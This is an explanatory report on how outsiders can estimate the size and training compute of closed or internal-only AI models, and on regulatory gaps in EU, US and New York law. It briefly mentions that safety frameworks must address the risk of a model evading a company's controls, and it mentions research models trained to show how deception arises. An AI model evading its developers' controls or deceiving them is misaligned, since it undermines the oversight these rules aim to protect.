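*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count by testing how many obscure facts the model knows. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it has to store a fact such as the year a particular provincial museum opened. Other researchers have estimated that a parameter holds only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge. Even if the model can guess that the museum opened between 1500 and 2025, it needs about 9 bits to pick the right year.

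The idea grew out of an informal test in which Li and a few colleagues asked each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but produced fake names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

For the formal version, Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. GPT-5 wrote many of the easier questions. For the harder ones, Li used Wikidata and the publication records of computer scientists, since a model cannot write questions about facts it can't recall. He then tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their parameter counts. He estimates a closed model's size by finding the point on the line that matches its score.

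The line fits well, accounting for 91 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86 per cent within a factor of three. The 90 per cent prediction band extends about threefold in each direction, so if the best estimate for a closed model is one trillion parameters, the band runs from roughly 330 billion to three trillion.

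Small changes in the score have large effects on the estimate. Li calculates that if capability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. This implies that doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points. A model that lost ten points by refusing to answer would then look four to five times smaller than it is. Li reports that refusals can lower the scores of heavily safety-tuned models by tens of points, so he treats the size estimates for those models as lower bounds.

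The method does not seem to go out of date. Newer models do better than older ones of the same size on reasoning tests, but Li found no clear improvement in factual recall across 100 open-weight models with known release dates. An outsider can therefore compare a new model with older ones.

Li tested 201 models from 27 companies and estimates the sizes of 97 closed ones. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for active parameters. Both are much lower than 0.910, though part of the drop may reflect a narrower range of sizes. It makes sense that total parameters predict the score better, because a fact can sit in an expert that the model rarely uses. But training compute depends on active parameters, which the method estimates less well.

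A developer could also distort the result. Li published his questions, so anyone could train a model on the answers and make it look larger. A model trained mainly on synthetic text, or on a narrow selection of documents, would probably look smaller than it is.

Li's questions can also help identify related models. If two models give the same wrong answers about rare facts, they probably share parameters or a training history. An outsider who found that an anonymous model was a retrained version of a known one could start an estimate of its training compute from the known model's pre-training compute.

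### Estimating size from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size by testing how well it has memorised texts that nearly every developer's training data should contain, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and religious works. The tester gives the model fragments of different lengths from many texts and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorised more of the texts, so they get more words right. The tester also measures accuracy on little-known works, to separate memorisation from a general ability to guess words.

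This produces hundreds of accuracy figures for each model. Nikolić uses a standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, to combine them into the single score z that best separates the models, and then converts z into a size:

size = A × e^(B × z)

He chose A and B to fit 19 dense open-weight models, with an R² of 0.95. A second test compares two models to determine which is larger, and is right about 90 per cent of the time. The final estimate is the higher of the minimum sizes given by the two methods.

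Nikolić presents the results as lower bounds on total parameters. The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models he checked, but with so few models the true failure rate could be as high as 17 per cent. He also applied the method to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

A lower bound on a model's parameter count can support a suspicion that the model is large, but it can't show that a model is small. It also doesn't give a lower bound on training compute. For the same number of training tokens, a dense model with 600 billion parameters would need 18 times as much pre-training compute as a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that, like DeepSeek-V3, uses only one parameter in 18 for each token.

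The method also assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide the model's size. That is reasonable for most commercial models but not for models from a developer avoiding the authorities. Such a developer could presumably train its model to misquote *Alice in Wonderland*.

### Price and speed

A high price doesn't reliably indicate a large model, even though larger models cost more to run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of large open-weight models with their published sizes, using data from the last quarter of 2025. Prices did not rise steadily with total parameters, and models with similar numbers of active parameters could have quite different prices. Most hosts also charged close to the developer's official price, so similar prices from a dozen hosts are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Several of the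 researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, but this gives them no obvious reason to play down the link between size and price.

Profit margins can affect a model's price more than its size does. Epoch AI noted in early 2025 that R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI's o1 cost $60, though they performed about equally well on benchmarks. Epoch attributed most of this 27-fold difference to OpenAI's margin. Free codenamed models have no price from which to estimate size.

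Speed has a similar problem. Li, He and colleagues sent about a million requests for DeepSeek-V3.2 to the faster hosts and measured an average speed about 90 per cent higher than through DeepSeek's own service. The model was nominally the same, so the difference came mostly from the hosts.

Combining price and speed with assumptions about hardware gives better estimates than price alone. The paper on obscure facts puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, which may be narrower than the threefold band around its own estimates. But the assumptions have to be right, and an outsider usually doesn't know which chips a service uses or how many customers share them.

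### Why size does not give compute

The token formula also needs the number of training tokens, which outsiders cannot determine by testing the model. Among the seven small language models in the European Commission's examples, the largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the largest model.

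Suppose the test of obscure facts gives an estimate of one trillion parameters for an anonymous model. The table combines the uncertainty range of that estimate with invented but plausible ranges for the other two quantities. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token, and the two GLM models discussed earlier use similar shares, but other designs use more.

| | Low | Middle | High |
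|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 330 billion | 1 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Share active for each token | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 25 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |

The high estimate is about 65 times the low one. At the low end, the developer would not have to notify the Commission, although the ordinary duties for general-purpose models could still apply. At the high end, the model is far above the European threshold and just below New York's. The three quantities are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the realistic range is narrower, but it still includes the European threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to these estimates.

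An outsider can narrow the range with other information. For example, if a token-count match shows that the model belongs to a family whose developer publishes its designs, the share of active parameters is easier to guess. The number of training tokens usually remains unknown.

### What Epoch AI estimates for closed models

Epoch AI maintains the best-known public collection of compute estimates. The first model in it with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. By extrapolating the trend, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These counts include only notable models that developers have announced and whose compute Epoch can estimate.

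In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it acknowledged that the exact numbers were uncertain. OpenAI had not published the training compute for either model.

Epoch reasoned that new reinforcement learning methods could let a model match the performance of a much larger one with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match one with $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and time, and competitors were already ahead of it in programming. The argument is plausible, but it depends on reported spending and OpenAI's likely motives, not on any direct measurement of GPT-5.

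The conclusion covers only the final training run. Epoch thought that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The case also shows the danger of extrapolating from product names. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had continued the pattern. An outsider who relied on the pattern would have estimated GPT-5's compute at ten times New York's threshold.

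Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship, which it called GPT-6, to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no outside estimate of the training compute of this or any other closed model released that year seems to be public. Epoch's *Data Insights* lists ten analyses published between 16 September and 18 November 2026. One covers GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores, but none estimates the compute of a closed 2026 model. An estimate could exist elsewhere, such as in Epoch's model database, but according to Epoch's *Data on AI Models*, the amount of public information limits what the database can cover.

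Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also works from the other direction, starting with the chips each company has to estimate how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These figures are for whole companies, and only a small part of a company's research computing goes into the models it releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12.3 per cent of Zhipu's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. Applying OpenAI's share to MiniMax would underestimate MiniMax's spending on final runs by a factor of 2.4, and the result would still have to be divided among several models.

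Denain and Wu's assumptions also give a rough price for crossing a threshold. At 1.50 to 3 dollars per H800 hour and 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs between 12 million and 56 million dollars in chip time, and New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. A company whose entire computing budget is below the price of a threshold probably hasn't crossed it, but a larger budget shows only that the company could have.

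## Job advertisements, publication patterns and investor filings

Job advertisements, research publications and investor filings can tell outsiders about a developer even if they can't access its models. They can therefore point to a model that nobody outside the company can test, or to a company that nobody has thought of testing. They can't show how much compute was used to train a model, and each can have an innocent explanation.

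### How researchers classify job advertisements

A company usually needs people before it can train a large model, so its job advertisements may appear months before the model exists, earlier than most other public signals.

Researchers who study job advertisements mostly want to count AI workers, and they struggle mainly to separate the people who build AI from those who use it. Older studies counted whole occupations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this counts too many people, because only some members of an occupation build AI, and also misses AI work in occupations that don't sound like AI. The second error matters more for finding an overlooked developer, because an insurer that trains its own model might advertise for a "quantitative analyst".

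Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, describe CSET's newer method, which reads the text of each advertisement:

1. Experts read 1,023 American job postings and labelled 230 of them as AI development, judging mainly by the duties.
2. The researchers wrote more than 60 rules. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counts in favour, and the job title "attorney" counts against. Some rules put a question about the posting to a language model.
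3. Software compared the rules' verdicts and gave each of 50,000 postings a provisional label.
4. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on those labels and tested it on 108 postings that they had labelled by hand.

The classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs in the test and wrongly flagged 7 of the 63 other jobs. (The text and a table in the brief disagree about which group had 45 postings, but only this reading reproduces the published percentages.)

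Rathinam and Kinoshita then ran the classifier on 484.6 million postings from 2010 to early 2026, and it flagged 1.6 million, or 0.3 per cent. At the test's error rate it would have flagged more than 50 million, so the test postings must have been unusually hard to classify. The error rate on ordinary postings must be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the test. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary posting in a thousand, about 485,000 of the 1.6 million would be mistakes.

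A more basic problem for finding undeclared models is that the classifier puts all jobs designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI in one class, which had 331,445 postings in 2025. The class covers both a hospital's jobs adapting a downloaded model and a laboratory's jobs training a frontier model.

### Which jobs point to a large training run

An outsider has to read the advertised duties to tell these employers apart. The table is a rough guide based on judgement about what each kind of work is for, and nobody has tested it as a classifier.

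| Duties in the advertisement | Likely purpose | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one training run going across thousands of chips | Large-scale pre-training | The company sells computing services or software to developers |
| Collecting and filtering trillions of tokens of text | Large-scale pre-training | The company runs a search engine or supplies data |
| Predicting how performance grows with compute | Planning a larger run | The team studies small models and publishes the results |
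| Building practice environments for reinforcement learning | Further training | The company is adapting somebody else's open-weight model |
| Making answers faster and cheaper | Serving existing models | Reinforcement learning also needs cheap answers |
| Helping customers install and use a model | Selling existing models | The company resells another developer's model |

Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) covers the jobs open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, while research jobs made up only 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

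Both companies train frontier models, so a small share of research jobs is not evidence that a company doesn't train them. The number of research openings is more useful. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. A start-up with 20 openings, all in research, would have a far higher share but might be much less able to carry out a large training run.

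Denain and Hutcheson also warn that 20 open jobs could mean a large, growing team or one that doesn't exist yet. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

Companies also differ in how openly they advertise jobs. xAI listed 27 jobs preparing human data for its models, while other companies outsource such work or hire for it less visibly. A developer avoiding the authorities could recruit only through personal contacts. Companies take advertisements down once they fill a job, so outsiders can track changes in hiring only if they saved the earlier advertisements.

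### Author lists and earlier models

Papers come later than job advertisements because researchers normally write up work they have already done, but author lists show who works where. An outsider can compare successive papers to see a team grow or notice that somebody with experience of large training runs has joined. A long author list is weak evidence of a large project, since some companies credit nearly everyone.

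A company's earlier, smaller models are better evidence. A company that has trained one has working software, a dataset and people who have dealt with a run that went wrong, so it could attempt a larger run if it can get the chips. But many companies have good reasons to stop at small models, which are cheaper to run and good enough for a phone or a customer service desk.

### When the papers stop

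Researchers can also reveal secret work when they stop publishing. The classic case involves Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who discovered in 1940, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed while serving as a lieutenant during the war that articles about uranium, once regular in foreign publications, had stopped appearing. He concluded that foreign governments had classified the research and were building an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum's timeline dates his letters to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov to 1942.

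Flerov was right, including in his inference that secrecy explained the silence. In November 1940, the British scientific adviser Peter Blackett sent the Royal Society four papers on uranium fission that their authors could not publish "owing to the necessity of secrecy", as he wrote in a letter reproduced in The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007).

But the Soviet leadership learned of the Western programmes from spies, not from Flerov. The spies reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*. An archive's introduction to a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 to intelligence reports and pressure from his own scientists. The army recalled Flerov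 from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work he had inferred, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

How much a silence reveals depends on how surprising it would be without a secret project:

odds after = odds before × P(silence | secret project) / P(silence | no secret project)

Fission had been a busy subject in several countries, so it was unlikely that everyone had lost interest at once when the papers stopped. The war could also explain the silence, because it had given physicists other work and disrupted the journals. If a secret bomb programme was certain to stop the papers, and wartime disruption alone had a one in five chance of doing so, the silence multiplied the odds of a secret programme by five.

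AI companies have commercial reasons for silence even when they have nothing to hide from a regulator. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 openly but did not publish the training compute of either. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of companies with an undeclared frontier model and 60 per cent of other AI companies published nothing about their training, a company's silence would multiply the odds that it has such a model by only 1.5. This ratio will be small wherever secrecy is common.

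A sudden drop in publishing is more informative than a habit of secrecy, but it takes time to detect. If a team publishes one paper every two months on average, at irregular intervals, the chance that any given paper will be followed by a gap of at least six months is about 5 per cent (e^−3). An outsider would have to wait about half a year before the silence meant much, and even then the team might have disbanded or come under stricter legal review.

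### Xiaomi, with hindsight

Before Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha in March 2026, public information already linked the company to large models. Its model team, MiMo, was led by Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, and had published smaller models.

The hire showed ambition and gave Xiaomi someone who had worked at a successful laboratory. After the announcement, Luo wrote, "People ask why we move so fast. I saw it firsthand building DeepSeek R1," The Standard reported. But companies also hire well-known researchers to improve existing products or impress investors. Outsiders couldn't tell from the appointment how many chips Xiaomi had or whether it had started a large training run.

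The team's earlier models showed that it could train a model from start to finish, but not that it was near a legal threshold. MiMo-7B, from 2025, has seven billion parameters. By the token formula, a dense model of that size would have to process about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Hunter Alpha's advertised size was roughly 140 times that of MiMo-7B.

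Together, the two facts justified only putting Xiaomi on a list of companies to watch. That list would have been useful once Hunter Alpha appeared, because the clues for and against DeepSeek being the developer both fitted a company that employed former DeepSeek researchers. An outsider who had been tracking staff moves would have had Xiaomi among the candidates.

This judgement benefits from hindsight. Testing the signal would require counting every company that hired a comparable researcher and published a small model, including those that then produced nothing notable. If there were 20 and two went on to train a frontier model, the signal would be wrong nine times out of ten. Even Xiaomi is not a confirmed case under the legal definition, because Hunter Alpha's training compute is unknown.

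### What a prospectus reveals

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which describes its business, costs and risks. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

MiniMax spent $10.6 million on research and development in 2022, $189.0 million in 2024, and $180.3 million in the first nine months of 2025. It attributed the growth in its operating expenses up to 2024 mainly to third-party cloud services for training.

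Even if MiniMax had spent its whole 2024 research budget on computing, its final training runs would have cost about $43 million, based on Denain and Wu's estimate that such runs take 22.6 per cent of computing spending. That falls inside their price range for 10^25 FLOP, so it isn't possible to tell from MiniMax's accounts whether it crossed the European threshold that year. Reaching New York's threshold would have cost at least $120 million, almost three times the estimate for all its final runs combined. MiniMax could have reached it only by putting most of its research budget into one model, which is very unlikely.

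The documents also show where the computing happened. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax owns no training clusters and rents from cloud companies in China and Singapore. The prospectus identifies these companies only by letters. Zhipu bought computing hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. A regulator could ask such suppliers for records if it could identify them.

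Zhipu lost $329 million on revenue of $27.3 million in the first half of 2025, largely because of computing costs, according to a Caixin Global (2025) summary marked as AI-generated. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that Zhipu planned to spend about 70 per cent of the net proceeds from its listing on developing general-purpose models. The plan shows that Zhipu intended to keep training models but doesn't identify any of them, and Pony Alpha appeared anonymously on OpenRouter only a month later.

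### Anthropic's filing, and OpenAI's missing one

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission that day without any financial figures. The public version followed on 26 October. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, American rules do not require a company to publish its filing until 15 days before it begins presenting the offer to investors.

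Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, which is the figure that matters most here. Outsiders have to estimate it because Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost, although its IPO filing runs to 335 pages, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes.

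If final training runs took 9.6 per cent of the $5.93 billion, the share that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, they cost about $570 million. That would pay for one to five runs at New York's threshold. Nobody doubted that Anthropic could afford such a run. For a less familiar company, the same calculation could be a reason to ask questions, but it would not show whether the money had bought one large model or many small ones.

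Future commitments are more informative than past costs because Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but they are also easier to hide. Anthropic blacked out the total in its October filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Reuters had reported at least $518 billion from the confidential draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed an amended version a week later, with purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion. The three figures count different things, so the last doesn't show that the earlier two were wrong. Much of this capacity will serve customers, and that is the usual innocent explanation for a large computing contract.

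OpenAI has also filed confidentially, but its documents were not public when Anthropic began trading on 19 November. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* (2026).

### What private companies can keep to themselves

A private American company generally doesn't have to publish its accounts, its computing contracts or the names of its suppliers. It can choose which details of a funding round to announce. Investors may see much more, but they must normally keep it confidential.

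Some of this information comes out anyway. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year and paid nearly half of that to Microsoft.

A business partner can also disclose what the developer doesn't. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that Anthropic's reported contract for $1.25 billion a month of computing from xAI appeared in SpaceX's filing before Anthropic's own filing was public. An outsider investigating a private developer can therefore check the documents of its listed suppliers and shareholders. This fails if the developer rents from another private company, or if the contract is too small for a large supplier to mention.

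Listed companies can be opaque too, because they report on the whole business. Xiaomi also makes phones and cars, so its research spending covers far more than language models. Many developers mistook its model for DeepSeek's, even though Xiaomi is listed in Hong Kong.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. For two years, the company published no research, and its website had little beyond a short mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). It had no product or revenue when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. If heavy funding and a lack of publications are signs of an undeclared model, SSI should be a very strong candidate.

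Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reports that SSI had raised $1 billion and then another $2 billion before Nvidia invested $5 billion in July 2026. If SSI had spent all of the first $3 billion on research computing, and a tenth of that on final runs, it could have paid for at least five runs at the European threshold and perhaps one or two at New York's. This estimate is generous because SSI also had to pay salaries. It is also rough because it uses prices for Nvidia chips, while *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that SSI had mainly used Google's.

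A company that can afford to train a model has not necessarily trained one. Nvidia's investment in SSI is some evidence that SSI's research is promising, since Nvidia reportedly had rare access to that secret work. Xataka argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much without reasonable certainty that the work was going somewhere. But the investment doesn't show that SSI has a finished model, and Nvidia had another reason to invest. It won a prominent customer away from Google, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggests that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

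SSI's statements suggested that a large run was still to come. It expected the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, and Sutskever said that it had research worth scaling up. A company that had already trained a model at full scale could have said the same, but the remarks fit better with one that had been running smaller experiments. SSI's silence is also weak evidence, because it had said from the start that it would not release intermediate products, so outsiders had no change of behaviour to notice.

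Better evidence of a model came in August 2026. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that has also invested, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but didn't name it. Investors are well placed to know about such models, but they also have an interest in raising expectations. SSI doesn't seem to have launched a model by early September, and any launch since then is unconfirmed.

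Even if SSI has trained a model above both thresholds, it may not have broken any rule. Its last reported revenue was zero, so New York would not require it to register. It would have to notify the European Commission if it put such a model on the EU market. If it kept the model in-house, whether it had to notify the Commission would depend on which internal uses EU law covers.

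## Models used only inside the company that built them

If Safe Superintelligence has a working model, it is an internal-only model, used only by its developer's own staff and systems. This is the hardest kind for outsiders to study. They can't prompt the model, so they have no token counts or answers to compare. It also has no leaderboard entry and no model card, the document in which a developer describes a released model's abilities and risks.

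*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal use from development. A model in internal use does work for the company, such as writing its software, analysing its users' behaviour or designing experiments for the next model. It often has fewer safeguards than a public model and more access to the company's computers. A company can move from trying a model out to relying on it without a clear date when use began, which makes laws that impose duties on use harder to apply.

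Most models used only internally are released later. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. An outsider looking for internal models is therefore mostly trying to learn of a model some months before its release, unless the company never means to release it.

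### The American voluntary scheme

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that the world's most capable AI models are used only inside the companies that built them, out of reach of government testing. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls these "undisclosed models". It says that every leading company has them and estimates that, as of early 2026, they were about two months ahead of the best public models.

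Its main target is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the US government test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and other bodies are to develop classified tests of hacking ability to determine which models the scheme covers.

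The scheme's access and testing rules apply only to models that a developer plans to release outside the company. The order also mentions cooperation to determine whether models "under development" are covered, but the institute finds it unclear whether this involves any government access.

The institute sees the same gap in the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on 12 June on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models. According to a reportedly leaked copy of the letter, the controls named those two models and did not cover successors. A foreign employee could therefore have lost access to Mythos 5 but kept access to a better model. The department eased the controls on Mythos 5, then lifted those on Fable 5 on 30 June.

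The institute suggests extending the voluntary scheme to undisclosed models, requiring companies to give agencies access to them, or having companies report regularly on their best internal models. Under each option, a company would have to disclose any model, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's best model on the classified tests.

The order does leave a gap, since a scheme built around planned releases doesn't cover a model with no planned release. The size of the gap is less certain, because the institute cites no measurement for the two-month lead and also claims that companies use their best models "for months" before outsiders learn of them, which is a longer delay. The proposed trigger also has a practical problem, because a model usually improves throughout its training and a company could have to report every saved version that beat the previous one.

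The scheme doesn't help outsiders decide whether a model is undeclared. A company that stays out breaks no rule. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that nobody outside can see the criteria, whereas the European AI Office's powers have a published legal basis. Without the criteria, even an outsider who knew everything about a model couldn't work out whether the scheme covered it.

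### Where the laws stop

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean the number of users, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on unapproved deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody.

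The second gap is that the rules require assessments at fixed moments, while internal models keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable. Under the American state laws, the company itself defines which changes are big enough to require a new disclosure, so a series of small changes may never require one. The EU's code calls for a new assessment when a change materially undermines the old one, but the developer judges that too.

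The third gap matters most for finding undeclared models because it is circular. A regulator can demand information only from a company that the law covers, but whether the law covers a company depends on facts, such as its training compute, that the regulator can't demand until it knows the law applies. Under the federal bill, a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of its duties, and the authorities would learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

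The table sets the four sets of rules beside the executive order.

| Rules | Do they reach internal use? | What the authority gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | A general description of the developer's safety process, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed test results for a model that is not on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries every three months, and incident reports | A register of covered developers, or the data behind the summaries |
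| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a model in the state | The same, plus registration | A list of each developer's internal models, or the data behind the summaries |
| Federal bill | Yes, but it can punish only release | Code, data and weights, if it asks | Anything from developers it does not know about |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only before a planned release | Early access, if the developer agrees | Models that the developer keeps |

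New York comes closest to solving this problem, because its register at least gives officials a list of companies to question. Those companies must also describe the catastrophic risks of their internal use of models in quarterly summaries. If a developer described risks that no released model could pose, DIGIT would have a reason to ask the developer which model it meant.

The summaries cover the assessment of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state for checking them. A company can describe an unusually capable model in bland terms. California's authorities should already have some summaries, but New York's cannot receive any before 2027.

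Both states do require each large developer to publish one document, a safety framework, on its website. In it, the developer must explain how it assesses the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's controls. A detailed section on these risks suggests that the company uses capable models internally, though every large developer has to cover the subject.

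### Does the AI Act reach a model that is not on the market?

The dispute in Europe is over whether the EU AI Act covers purely internal models. If it does not, their providers cannot owe a notification under it. The Act's wording supports both sides.

The argument that the Act does not cover models used only in-house starts from Article 2. That article applies the Act to companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems (working products built around one or more models), but only to those "placing on the market" general-purpose models. The omission of "putting into service" for models suggests that merely using one in-house is not enough for the Act to apply. Article 3 supports this reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing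 and development that comes before release or use.

Pistillo accepts that this wording looks clear on the surface, and then argues that most internal models fall under the Act anyway. With the European Commission's own reading of the exceptions added as a last step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A bare model is of little use for real work, so the company builds it into a tool with access to files, software and computers. The result is an AI system.
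2. The company gives the tool to its staff. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
4. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that a model with systemic risk cannot use this exemption.

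Pistillo also points out that the opposite reading would, oddly, make the Act cover an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most powerful model.

The second step is open to challenge because it depends on where the tool is used. A developer whose staff all work in California may not be using it "in the Union". Article 2 also covers foreign companies when the output of their AI system is used in the EU, such as when a Dublin office uses research produced by a tool in San Francisco. But that provision covers AI systems, not the models to which the duty to notify applies.

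The third step is a bigger weakness because it rests on a recital. Recitals help to interpret a law but can't override its articles, a principle that Pistillo himself applies to a different recital. Supporters of coverage have to show that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means, because the definition in Article 3 prevails if the two conflict.

Pistillo also suggests reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. He is less confident in this reading because it nearly erases the difference between the two phrases in Article 2.

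Article 2(6) exempts only models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. To interpret this, Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By that analogy, a small model trained to show how deception might arise would be exempt, but a model that makes a company's training runs more efficient would not. He concedes that the line is blurred, because some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at the CERN particle accelerator, and a discovery about how models learn can soon be used in a product.

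The European Commission takes a middle position. According to its *General FAQ*, the duties cover models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. "Essential" can be read in different ways. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its code in the second quarter of 2026. A company whose internal-only model writes much of the software behind its paid service could argue that the model isn't essential, because its engineers would have managed without it, only more slowly.

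The Commission had also promised to clarify which duties apply during development, before a model reaches the market. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Orrick, found no significant explanation of this in the final guidelines.

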